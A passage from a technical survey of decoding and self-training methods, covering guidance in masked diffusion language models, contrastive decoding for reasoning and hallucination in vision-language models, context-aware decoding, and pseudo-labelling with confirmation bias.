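A misread prompt can produce a negative correlation. If success means a picture of a chess piece but the model takes "queen" to mean a monarch, guidance most favours the tokens that make success less likely. The model could calculate d during generation, but calculating q requires someone to define success.

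The covariance formula describes single steps better than it explains the total benefit. Zhou and colleagues found that most steps had no detectable positive effect, even on prompts that depended on guidance. The usual reason was a lack of tilt, which accounted for 98% of these steps on length prompts, 82% on sentiment prompts and 51% on keyword prompts. On keyword prompts, applying guidance only at the steps with a detectable effect recovered about 18% of the full gain. They conclude that the benefit is more diffuse than their measurements could detect, but do not establish how it builds up.

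### Four fates of prompts

The main experiment used LLaDA-Instruct, an open masked diffusion model, on 13 tasks with 200 prompts each. The tasks included using a list of keywords, keeping to a length, writing with positive sentiment and avoiding commas. For every prompt, the researchers generated 24 outputs of 64 tokens at each of nine guidance scales from 1 to 5. They used fixed rules to check whether each output succeeded, except on sentiment, where they used a classifier.

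They then sorted the prompts by how success changed with the scale:

- 62% needed guidance, meaning that at least one scale raised their success rate by more than 10 percentage points.
- 23% succeeded without it. Their unguided success rate was at least 80%, and guidance changed it little.
- 9% were worse off with guidance. Their success rate fell by more than 10 points at a scale of 5, without a compensating gain at another scale.
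- 4% failed either way, with at most one success at any scale.

The remaining 2% fitted none of these patterns. A second model, Dream-7B, gave similar shares of 63%, 21%, 10% and 3%.

In every task, guidance helped some prompts and harmed others, as these examples show. The last two columns give average success without guidance and at the strongest guidance scale.

| Task | Need guidance | Succeed without it | Harmed | Fail either way | Success at w = 1 | Success at w = 5 |
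|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ten keywords | 93% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Avoid commas | 90.5% | 8.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 49% | 88% |
| Keep to a length | 82.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 0.5% | 33% | 56% |
| Positive sentiment | 65.5% | 20% | 13.5% | 1% | 59% | 58% |
| Use a keyword a set number of times | 27.5% | 43.5% | 29% | 0% | 84% | 84% |

On the task of repeating a keyword, average success was 84% both without guidance and with guidance at the strongest scale. The average did not change because guidance harmed 29% of the prompts but improved others enough to offset the loss.

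The harm also depends on the guidance scale. On the length task, success rose from 33% without guidance to 88% at a scale of 1.5, then fell to 56% at a scale of 5. The researchers judged harm at a scale of 5, so the 9% is higher than what a user would see at a low scale.

The 62% is probably too high as well. Each success rate comes from only 24 outputs, and a prompt counts as needing guidance if the best of eight guided scales beats the unguided result by more than 10 points. A prompt with a true success rate of 50% at every scale would pass this test more than half the time by chance. Average success rose by a large amount on several tasks, so much of the benefit is real, but the exact share of prompts that need guidance is uncertain.

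### When guidance stops mattering

Zhou and colleagues also measured how long guidance stays useful. They generated part of an output with guidance, then completed it many times with guidance and many times without. The commitment horizon is the earliest point at which switching guidance off makes the results worse by no more than a chosen tolerance, provided the same is true at every later point. They tested seven switching points, from 5% to 60% of the way through generation.

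Commitment often came early. In a run with 48-token outputs, at the median horizon, 70% of positions were still masked on keyword prompts, 78% on length prompts and 55% on sentiment prompts. These medians cover only prompts that benefited from guidance and reached a safe switching point. The order of the three types changed with 64-token outputs, so the figures are not fixed for each prompt type.

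A partial output can determine that a keyword will appear before most of the text exists, without determining where. In one experiment, researchers replaced a required keyword with a wrong token halfway through generation in 100 outputs. The model could not restore the keyword in the same place, but it wrote it somewhere else in 96% of cases with guidance and 92% without.

On all 13 tasks, the researchers could rule out a drop in average success of more than three percentage points, a margin set in advance, when guidance was switched off at each prompt's horizon. But these averages include prompts with no safe switching point, for which guidance stayed on and the difference was therefore zero. Such prompts made up 4% to 49% of the total on 12 tasks and all of it on the other. Among only the prompts that did switch, the researchers could not rule out a drop of more than three points on five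 tasks, where average losses were 1.6 to 3.3 points.

The horizon also depends partly on the individual output. When the researchers applied the recorded horizons to newly generated outputs, the success rate over all 2,600 prompts was 69%, compared with 72% with guidance throughout, even though only 35% of the prompts had a recorded horizon.

On sentiment prompts, continuing guidance past the horizon lowered success from 70.8% to 66.6%. Late guidance also made the text less fluent on 11 of the 12 tasks where the comparison was possible, with fluency measured by the text's probability under another language model.

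These results and those of the image experiments both fit the idea that early steps settle much of the outcome, even though early guidance caused the harm in the image experiments. On the text tasks, early guidance usually pushed toward an output that met the instruction, whereas in the image experiments it reduced variety and could remove a less likely mode.

No single switching time worked well for all prompts. Task type explained only about 10% of the variation in horizons. Using each prompt's own horizon beat the best single switching time by 9.5 to 13.4 points on the three main task types.

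None of the model's top probability, its entropy, or the gap between guided and unguided predictions tracked the horizon consistently across tasks. A predictor trained on confidence, entropy and the order in which the model filled positions did somewhat better than chance within a task, but no better than chance on types of task it had not seen. The model's confidence in a partial output therefore does not reliably show whether guidance still matters.

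### Reopening filled positions

A masked diffusion model normally cannot revise tokens it has already filled in, so changing the guidance scale later may not undo an early mistake. To correct such mistakes, the researchers tried masking some of the filled positions again and letting the model continue with guidance.

They tried this on 396 prompts whose outputs had failed. In 196 cases, the output reached a state that would probably have led to success but then lost it, which they call collapse. In the other 200, the chance of success never rose. They reopened one or three positions, either halfway to the horizon or shortly after the chance of success peaked.

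When the model continued from the partial output at the earlier point with nothing reopened, it succeeded in 36.9% of the collapse cases and 9.1% of the others. Reopening three positions at that point raised these rates to 54.5% and 24.3%. The gains show that some errors persisted because the model had no chance to revise them, even though it could produce a successful alternative. But most outputs that had never been close to success still failed.

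The choice of positions made little difference. The method that used the most compute ran many trial completions to estimate how each position affected the chance of success, and it gained 16 points at the earlier stage. Choosing positions by the model's confidence when it filled them required no extra runs and gained 15 points. At the later stage, the confidence method gained 16 points and the trial-completion method gained 14.

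When the researchers reopened a single position, these two methods chose the same one 14 to 36% of the time but repaired about the same number of outputs. None of the five methods they compared chose positions at random, so the results do not show that reopening a random position would work.

The experiment used the success test to select failed outputs for reopening, though reopening does not itself supply the right answer. A system without such a test could not identify the failed outputs and might reopen correct ones. The earlier keyword experiment offers limited reassurance about this risk. When the researchers reopened a position that held a required keyword, the word still appeared in the final text 98% of the time with guidance and 97% without.

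### Guidance based on low-confidence positions

Confidence can also determine what guidance pushes away from. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking*, replace the usual reference with one that changes at every step:

1. The model processes the current text, including the prompt and the positions filled so far.
2. For each filled position, the method takes the model's highest token probability as its confidence.
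3. It makes a copy of the text and masks the positions with the lowest confidence. In the main experiments, it masks 70% of the filled positions.
4. The model processes the copy, and the guidance formula pushes the original prediction away from this second one.

The method then uses the guided prediction to fill positions that are still blank. It hides tokens only in the copy, so unlike reopening, it doesn't let the model replace a wrong token.

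LLaDA scored higher with this method than with either standard guidance or no guidance on all ten reported benchmarks. It scored lower with standard guidance than with no guidance on five of them. The table shows some of these results, in percent.

| Benchmark | No guidance | Standard guidance | Adaptive guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.1 | 29.4 | 33.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
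| Sudoku | 35.0 | 34.0 | 42.0 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 15.3 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.2 |

On Dream-7B, adaptive guidance raised the Sudoku score from 72% to 80% but lowered the score on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, from 73.3% to 72.5%.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing uncertain positions, because Li and colleagues varied the share of masked positions and the guidance scale but did not compare low-confidence positions with randomly chosen ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy was 45.9% when the method masked 10% of the filled positions, 47.8% at 70% and 46.0% at 90%. At 70%, the reference has lost most of the text, so it may work simply as a less informed version of the model.

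The formula also suggests how the method could entrench a mistake. The two inputs differ only in the hidden tokens, so guidance amplifies their influence on the rest of the text. In a calculation, this pushes later steps to agree with a doubtful intermediate result, which helps if the result is right but carries the error forward if it is wrong. The benchmark scores suggest that guidance helped more often than it hurt on most of these tasks, but they don't measure how many correct answers it turned into wrong ones.

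## Contrastive decoding and objects that are not in the picture

Contrastive decoding compares the next-token predictions of a strong language model, the "expert", with those of a weak one, the "amateur", and favours tokens that the expert rates much higher than the amateur does. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Contrastive Decoding* to reduce repetitive or rambling text. Small models write such text more often than large ones, so subtracting a small model's preferences should remove some of it. Like autoguidance in image generators, the method needs a weaker model that makes the same mistakes more strongly.

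Other researchers later applied contrastive decoding to vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes report objects that are not there, an error called object hallucination. The method improved scores on a standard test for this error, but later studies traced most of the improvement to other causes.

### The plausibility constraint

The basic score of a token is the logarithm of the expert's probability minus the logarithm of the amateur's. In one example, the expert gives the correct year, 1961, a probability of only 0.1 and puts much of the rest on repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu". The score ranks 1961 first because the amateur gives a high probability to the repetition.

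As with guidance for chatbots, this score alone can favour an implausible token. In the same example, "NetMessage" got the highest score, although the expert gave it a probability of only three in a billion. The score can also be too low for obvious tokens. After "unic", both models give the correct ending, "orn", a probability of about 99%, so it scores close to zero.

To prevent both errors, Li and colleagues added a plausibility constraint, which removes any token that the expert rates less than one-tenth as probable as its top token. Mu and colleagues later used the same one-tenth cutoff with system prompts. When the expert assigns nearly all the probability to one token, only that token remains and the contrast has no effect.

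The constraint also removes the right answer if the expert gives it too low a probability. With two possible answers, this happens whenever the right one has a probability below 1/11, or about 9%. The contrast with the amateur cannot then restore it, however strongly the amateur favours the wrong answer. Contrastive decoding can therefore correct the expert's mistakes only when the expert is not too confident in them.

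### Early results on reasoning and facts

In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) added the contrast to the expert's logits. This gives the guidance formula, with the amateur's prediction as the reference. Their expert was the open model LLaMA-65B, and their amateur had 1.5 billion parameters.

On GSM8K, accuracy was 51.0% with greedy decoding, 57.7% at a guidance scale of 1.25 and 44.6% at a scale of 2. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.0%. The constraint cannot explain the GSM8K gain, because it always keeps the expert's top token, so on its own it leaves greedy decoding unchanged. The constraint alone also did not improve majority votes over many samples.

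The method seems to magnify what the expert has learned and the amateur has not. Using an amateur with 7 billion parameters lowered accuracy on GSM8K. The method gave no consistent gain when the prompt did not ask for written reasoning steps, and it made little difference on harder competition problems. Factual recall got slightly worse, falling from 72.2% to 69.9% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA.

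*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes the amateur's predictions from an early layer of the same model, by applying the model's output step to the activations at that layer. When the model has to name the capital of Washington state, "Seattle" has a similar probability throughout the network, while "Olympia" gains probability in the later layers. Subtracting the early prediction therefore favours Olympia. At each token, the method picks the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's.

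On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points across four LLaMA models. Part of the gain came from the models answering more often. With the 33-billion-parameter model, refusals fell from 38.1% to 8.2%, which made many more answers informative, even though the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

The benefit did not carry over to some newer designs. In *Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?*, Fang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. On Qwen-MoE, DoLa scored below greedy decoding on all six tests, including 35.8% against 58.3% on HellaSwag. The early layers of this model already predict much the same tokens as the final layer, which leaves little to contrast. But DoLa also scored below greedy decoding on four of six tests with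 LLaMA-MoE, whose early layers do differ from the final layer, so a difference between layers is not enough for DoLa to help.

### Three amateurs for vision-language models

The vision-language methods use one model twice, once normally and once under conditions meant to make it hallucinate. They usually combine the logits at a guidance scale of 2 and keep the plausibility constraint. They differ in how they build the amateur:

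- Visual contrastive decoding adds random noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding leaves the image alone and puts a misleading role instruction before the prompt.
- Self-introspective decoding changes neither input. It uses attention in the early layers to rank the pieces of the image by importance, then passes only the least important ones to the remaining layers.

A model with poor visual evidence was expected to rely on learned associations. Shown a blurred dining table, it might report chairs because tables and chairs usually appear together. Subtracting this prediction would then suppress chairs that were not in the picture.

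The main evidence came from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are not. The methods' developers reported better POPE scores, and many of the comparisons used random sampling as the baseline. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, also found gains over sampling when they ran the methods themselves. On one set of POPE questions, the open model LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 83.8% with sampling, 86.6% with visual contrast, 85.2% with instruction contrast and 84.9% with self-introspective decoding.

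### More "Yes" answers

Yin and colleagues argue that these gains have two causes unrelated to hallucination. One is the plausibility constraint, which removes any answer less than a tenth as probable as the top answer. For a picture without a cell phone, the model gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so random sampling would answer wrongly about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "Yes", so sampling always returns "No", as greedy decoding would. On the questions above, the constraint alone raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%. This gain was larger than those from the full instruction and self-introspective methods, and more than half the gain from visual contrast.

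The other cause is a general push toward "Yes", which remains under greedy decoding. Whether it helps depends on which way the model already leans:

| Questions and method (greedy decoding) | Accuracy | Share of "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs, random absent objects: no contrast | 87.1% | 39.2% |
| Visual contrast | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| Self-introspective | 87.9% | 42.3% |
| GQA photographs, adversarially chosen absent objects: no contrast | 80.9% | 54.0% |
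| Visual contrast | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| Self-introspective | 79.9% | 57.8% |

The push towards "Yes" comes from the amateur. On the COCO questions, the model answered "Yes" only 28.2% of the time when it saw the noisy image and 23.6% of the time under the self-introspective changes. It mostly said "No" rather than inventing objects, and subtracting that preference favours "Yes".

To show that such a push is enough, the researchers tried two sham methods on the COCO questions. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave 87.6%. Changing the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities were close gave 89.6%, which beat both contrastive methods.

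Contrastive decoding did not help with image descriptions either. With greedy decoding, 21.6% of captions mentioned an absent object. The figure rose to 25.4% with visual contrast and 24.9% with self-introspective decoding.

The real method may work differently from a sham method that matches its total score, since contrast could still suppress some hallucinations among its other effects. Testing this requires looking at individual questions.

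### The shift inside the network

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026), Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions. They applied the model's output step to every layer and subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes". This margin is the log-odds of answering "Yes" rather than "No" if the network stopped at that layer.

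The contrastive shift is the margin with the normal input minus the margin with the amateur's input. At a guidance scale of 2, contrastive decoding adds this shift to the normal margin. A positive shift makes "Yes" more likely.

The researchers looked at the questions the model answered "Yes" under greedy decoding. The object was present in 3,453 cases, and the model had hallucinated it in about 260. A useful contrast would lower the margin for the hallucinated objects without changing it for the objects that were present.

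The network holds the information needed for this early on. A simple classifier trained on the activations detected from layer 8 whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.958. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. For questions about absent objects, a second classifier identified the wrong "Yes" answers from layer 12, with an AUC of 0.970.

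For visual contrast, the average shift on hallucinated answers stayed close to zero through layer 12 and peaked at +17.88 log-odds at layer 19. Later layers reduced it to +3.32. Computation at layer 19 can still affect the output, so the late peak is not a fault in itself. But the shift was in the wrong direction, as the final-layer figures show. In those figures, the AUC measures how well a shift away from "Yes" identifies the hallucinated answers.

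| Method | AUC | Mean shift, hallucinated objects | Mean shift, real objects | Hallucinated answers pushed toward "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| Instruction | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| Self-introspective | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

The visual method does no better than guessing, since the 95% confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.49 to 0.55. Self-introspective decoding has the highest AUC, but only because it pushes real objects toward "Yes" even more strongly than hallucinated ones. If a hallucinated "Yes" starts with log-odds of 1, or a probability of 73%, a shift of 1.61 raises the probability to 93%, so the method entrenches the error.

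Instruction contrast moves hallucinated answers in the right direction, but only by −0.17 on average. The median margin of the "Yes" answers was 3.16, so a shift that small would rarely change an answer.

The test could detect a useful shift. Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift from the classifier that detects object presence, and that shift reached an AUC of about 0.89.

### Why subtraction loses the useful signal

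Subtraction cancels whatever the two predictions have in common. Suppose the presence of an object adds 3 to the log-odds of "Yes" and its absence subtracts 3. The amateur retains 90% of this signal, so it adds or subtracts 2.7, and it also leans toward "No" by 2. The shift is then 3 − 2.7 + 2 = 2.3 for a present object and −3 + 2.7 + 2 = 1.7 for an absent one, so both answers move toward "Yes". The difference between present and absent objects was 6 in the original prediction but is only 0.6 in the shift.

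This explanation fits instruction contrast best, because its amateur receives the intact image. A classifier detected object presence from that amateur's activations with an AUC of 0.940, about the same as for the normal input. The AUC was only 0.777 for the visual amateur and 0.799 for the self-introspective one, although Bendre and colleagues write that all three amateurs retain the signal almost as well as the expert. Cancellation is therefore less complete in the visual and self-introspective methods.

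Their larger problem is that the error is usually weaker in the amateur's prediction than in the main one. For 96.5% of the hallucinated objects, the model was less likely to answer "Yes" with the noisy image than with the clear one.

### A constant works better

If the contrast carried information about individual images, replacing it with a single number should lower accuracy. The researchers added the same constant to the margin of every question. The best constant, 0.84 log-odds, gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.89% for the best contrastive method.

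They chose that constant on the same questions they used to score it, which inflates its score. A fairer comparison replaced each method's shifts with their average. This raised the accuracy of visual contrast from 85.04% to 86.48% and that of self-introspective decoding from 85.89% to 86.43%, but lowered that of instruction contrast from 85.04% to 84.93%. So in two of the three methods, varying the shift from question to question lowered accuracy.

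A constant that favors "Yes" can raise accuracy because most of the model's errors were wrong "No" answers. The model wrongly answered "No" to 1,047 of the 4,500 questions about present objects, but hallucinated an object in only about 260 of the 4,500 questions about absent ones. The constant corrects some of the wrong "No" answers, but it cannot remove any hallucinations and may add more. POPE accuracy can therefore go up while the model hallucinates more often.

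### Noise in place of contrast

The researchers compared the methods on captions that three models generated for 500 photographs. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that is not in the photograph, so lower is better. All contrastive results use a plausibility threshold of 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
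| Visual contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint without contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on every model. The constraint by itself also beat both contrastive methods, except for self-introspective decoding on LLaVA.

The researchers then kept the constraint but replaced the contrast on LLaVA with Gaussian noise that had the same average and spread. The noise contained no information about the picture, but the rate of hallucinated captions was 51.4% with noise matched to visual contrast and 51.5% with noise matched to self-introspective decoding. Both rates were also lower than with the constraint alone, for no obvious reason, so a gap of about two points in this test may be chance.

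Self-introspective decoding on LLaVA worked as intended for most of the ten most likely tokens at each step, raising 58.7% of those for objects in the picture and lowering 61.2% of those for absent ones. But in seven of the nine combinations of model and method, most tokens of both kinds moved in the same direction. The layer-by-layer analysis covers only one model and one benchmark, so its findings may not hold for newer or larger models.

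### Contrast with and without a passage

Contrast has worked better when a model must answer from a passage that contradicts its memory. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) presents context-aware decoding, which uses the same model without the passage as its reference. When asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, LLaMA answered "Two" even though the passage listed wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Without the passage, the model has only its outdated memory, so the reference favours "Two" more strongly and subtracting it helps.

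NQ-Swap tests this by replacing the answer in a passage with another name and counting the replacement as correct. LLaMA-30B scored 9.6% with greedy decoding and 37.7% with contrastive decoding. Its score on the original passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, a stronger model on this task, rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the altered passages but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the originals.

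When the passage agrees with what the model already knows, the reference also favours the right answer, so contrast can lower that answer's score. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, give the example of a question about who took over the role of Dumbledore. The model correctly answered Michael Gambon both without a passage and with one that named him, but contrast changed the answer to Richard Harris.

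Their remedy compares the model's predictions with and without the passage at each token. If the two are similar and the prediction without the passage is confident, the system uses the prediction without the passage. Otherwise, it uses the prediction with the passage if that one is confident. If neither condition holds, it contrasts the two. All tests used greedy decoding. On questions chosen to separate helpful from unhelpful passages, adding this procedure to context-aware decoding raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 27.6 points, although the researchers had tuned the thresholds on the same questions.

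Contrast determined only 1 to 2% of the tokens. In a smaller test with 100 questions of each type, removing contrast changed no score by more than a point, so the benefit came mainly from deciding when to use the passage. That decision remained difficult when passages contained a plausible wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B got 50% of those questions right without the passage, 29% with it and 31% with the new procedure.

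*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) changes the reference instead. Removing the passage also changes the instruction that refers to it, so the method uses two references to separate these effects. One keeps the instruction but replaces the passage with one from another question. The other keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it and answer from its own knowledge. The strength is 0.5 for the passage and 1.0 for the instruction.

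The instruction contrast acts mainly when the passage conflicts with the model's memory, which is when it is needed. The opposite instruction then brings out the memorised answer, and the contrast suppresses it. If the passage and memory agree, both instructions lead to the same answer, so there is little to subtract.

Across six models, standard context-aware decoding scored 7.8 points higher than sampling on passages that contradicted the model's memory, but 2.1 points lower on ordinary passages. The version with two references scored 7.2 points higher than sampling on the contradicting passages and 0.8 points higher on the ordinary ones. On ordinary passages, it got wrong 3.7% of the questions that sampling answered correctly, compared with 7.1% for standard context-aware decoding.

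Less random sampling does not explain these gains. Lowering the temperature raised the average by only 0.2 points, and on the two models tested with greedy decoding, the method with two references also beat every other method by 2.0 to 3.9 points. But answers count as correct here when they match the passage, so the method will also make a system follow false passages more faithfully.

Fang and colleagues also report gains over greedy decoding, with a reference built from parts of a mixture-of-experts model. They group the sub-networks in the last layer by how similar their predictions are, then push the most reliable group's prediction away from the other groups' predictions. Reliability depends on each sub-network's confidence and the size of its group. To make the reference worse, they also hide important words of the prompt from the less reliable groups.

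On Qwen-MoE, this method beat greedy decoding on all six tests, though by only half a point on one. HellaSwag accuracy rose from 58.3% to 77.5%. It was still 77.1% without the hidden words but fell to 58.6% without the confidence scores, so nearly all of the gain depended on which sub-networks served as the reference.

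## Self-training on a model's own labels

Unlike guidance and contrastive decoding, self-training puts a model's answers back into its weights, so a wrong answer can affect every later prediction. Developers use it when they have few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. For an image classifier, a common version has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on the labelled images.
2. Run it on the unlabelled images and record its predictions as pseudo-labels.
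3. Keep the pseudo-labels whose probability is above a threshold, such as 95%, and discard the rest.
4. Train on the true labels and the pseudo-labels together, either with the same network or with a fresh one.
5. Label the unlabelled images again with the new classifier, and repeat.

A "hard" pseudo-label records only the most likely class, such as "cat". A "soft" one keeps the whole distribution, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. If the network still predicts 70% and 30% when it trains on the image, the soft label doesn't push the prediction either way, while the hard label pushes it toward 100% cat. Hard labels therefore sharpen the prediction whether or not the animal is a cat.

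### Confirmation bias

A network that trains on its own wrong labels can fit them and grow more certain of them. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured this effect, known as confirmation bias, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with true labels for only 500 or 4,000 of the roughly 50,000 training images. The network generated soft labels for all the other images, with no confidence threshold, and updated them after each pass through the data. An entropy penalty sharpened its predictions.

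They also tried two remedies. The first was to include at least 16 images with true labels in every batch of 100. The second was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions and trains on the results, discouraging extreme confidence.

| Method | Error with 500 true labels | Error with 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
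| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

A network trained only on the true labels had an error of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Plain self-training therefore seems to have raised the error with 500 labels and lowered it with 4,000. The comparison is rough, because the network trained only on true labels had some extra regularisation and the researchers scored it on different images.

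During plain self-training, the network's average certainty on the images it got wrong rose sharply. Mixup and a minimum number of true labels per batch each reduced that certainty. With 500 true labels, an ordinary batch of 100 images contains about one true label, so pseudo-labels supply nearly all of the training signal. But raising the minimum did not always help. With mixup and 500 labels, a minimum of 64 per batch gave an error of 19.4%, perhaps because the network saw the same few labeled images too often.

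The strength of the entropy penalty mattered too. Arazo and colleagues combined it with a second penalty that discourages the network from putting every image in the same class. With both remedies in place, 500 true labels and a weak second penalty, increasing the entropy weight from 0.1 to 2 raised the error from 22.9% to 84.0%, close to the 90% that random guessing would give. With a stronger second penalty, increasing the entropy weight first lowered the error from 23.5% to 13.7%, then raised it to 25.9%.

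Labels used early in training have a large influence. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that confirmation bias gets worse as true labels become scarcer, and that much of the fitting to wrong labels probably happens early in training. Extra pseudo-labels from clustering the images helped more when added at that stage.

### When neighbours outvote a wrong label

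Self-training can also correct errors in a model's own labels, because the network does not have to fit each label in isolation. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) shows how this works when training also requires the network to give near neighbours the same answer. Near neighbours are images that differ only slightly, or that become nearly the same after data augmentation (alterations such as shifting or flipping).

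Suppose one cluster contains 1,000 bird photographs and another contains 1,000 aeroplane photographs. Each cluster consists of sets of five near-identical pictures, and the model must give one answer per set. The starting classifier has labelled 200 of the bird photographs as aeroplanes.

- If the errors are scattered at random, a set comes out wrong only when at least three of its five labels are wrong, which happens about 6% of the time. The consistent model that best fits the labels gets about 58 birds wrong instead of 200.
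- If the errors are all the seabirds, and seabirds look like one another but like no other birds, all five labels in each seabird set are wrong. The model can fit them perfectly and stay consistent, so all 200 errors remain.

Concentrated errors can still disappear if the group has enough near neighbours outside it. Wei and colleagues call this property expansion. Let P(V) be the share of a class that lies in some subset V, and let N(V) be all the near neighbours of V within the data, including V itself. Expansion by a factor c requires

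P(N(V)) ≥ min(c · P(V), 1)

for every V up to a certain size. The isolated seabirds have only one another as neighbours, so for them c is 1. The theorem on pseudo-labels requires c to be above 3 and fewer than a third of the labels in any class to be wrong. Under those conditions, the best model for an objective that combines fitting the labels with consistency satisfies

new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ,

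where μ is the share of images that small changes can carry into another class. The c in this bound can be no larger than 1 divided by the highest share of wrong labels in any class. If a fifth of the labels in each class are wrong, c is at most 5, and the bound is 10% plus 2.5μ.

The proof counts how often the new model disagrees with the labels it was trained on. If a class has 1,000 images, 200 of them have wrong labels, and c is 5, suppose the new model repeats the mistake on 100 of the mislabeled images. Consistency then forces the same wrong answer on at least 500 images, including the original 100. At most 200 of those 500 have wrong labels, so the model disagrees with at least 300 correct labels. Correcting the 100 images would add only 100 disagreements, all with wrong labels, so the corrected model fits the labels better.

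Wei and colleagues tested the idea on artificial images from ten groups, such as dogs and trucks. Self-training with a consistency penalty raised a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 95.7%, removing about 31% of its errors. They had also searched for images that the original classifier mislabelled but that were close to ordinary ones. The new classifier got 67% of these right, and it corrected those closest to ordinary images most often. This supports the explanation, but the search favoured errors with correctly labelled neighbours, so 67% is too high for errors in general.

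Adding consistency to pseudo-label training raised accuracy by between 0.3 and 19.1 points across six tests in which a classifier trained on one image collection was adapted to another without new labels. The largest gain was for a classifier trained on handwritten digits and adapted to digits with coloured backgrounds. It got 57.3% right before adaptation, 60.7% after training on pseudo-labels, and 79.8% when it was also trained to keep its answers consistent under small image changes chosen to alter them.

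### Dropping a misleading feature or relying on it more

Errors are often concentrated because they share a cause. For example, a classifier may have learned to use a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right answer in the labelled data but not elsewhere. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) worked out when self-training stops a classifier from using such a feature.

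Suppose a classifier tells two digits apart by a score. The score's sign gives the answer and its size gives the confidence. The digit's shape contributes m to the score. Its colour, which matched the digit in the labelled images but is random in the unlabelled ones, adds or subtracts 1. Chen and colleagues replace entropy with a simpler loss, exp(−|score|), which is small when the prediction is confident.

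- For a clear digit with an m of 2, the score is 3 or 1 and the average loss is 0.21. Without colour, the score is always 2 and the loss is 0.14, so training reduces the use of colour.
- For an ambiguous digit with an m of 0, the score is 1 or −1 and the loss is 0.37. Without colour, the score is 0 and the loss is 1, so training increases the use of colour.

Whether self-training increases or reduces reliance on the spurious feature depends on the mix of images. For linear classifiers, Chen and colleagues proved that self-training drives the weight on that feature toward zero if the starting classifier already makes substantial use of the real signal, relies little on the spurious feature and has a low average loss. A low loss isn't enough because, when most predictions are almost certain, those images barely change the classifier, and a few ambiguous ones can increase its reliance on colour.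 The proof therefore also assumes that the images are spread smoothly between confident and uncertain predictions.

In their experiments, self-training helped on one digit-recognition task and hurt on a nearly identical one. When colour matched the digit in 95% of the labelled images, the starting classifier got 82% right on images with random colours, and self-training raised this to 91%. When colour matched in 97%, accuracy started at 72% and fell to 67%. The starting accuracy needed for self-training to help was therefore somewhere between 72% and 82%, and it could be different for other tasks. In a third experiment, a classifier had learned to judge a person's gender from hair colour, and self-training on more varied faces raised its accuracy from 81% to 88%.

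A successful run can still make some right answers wrong. In a version with two classes of digits, self-training corrected the model's predictions on 349 of 10,000 test images and made 86 correct predictions wrong. The method also needs unlabelled data in which the spurious link is absent. If colour were correlated with the digit there too, shape and colour would seldom disagree, and little in training would push the model to drop either one.

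### Training a language model toward its likeliest answers

A language model can write its own training answers. In the version that Huang and colleagues study, the model samples several responses to each prompt and then trains on the one it assigns the highest probability. This can improve accuracy if the model's most likely response is better than its typical sample, which is the assumption behind their "sharpening mechanism". In each combination of model and task they examined, correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones.

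The method also needs the likeliest response to turn up among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

C = the average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the likeliest response).

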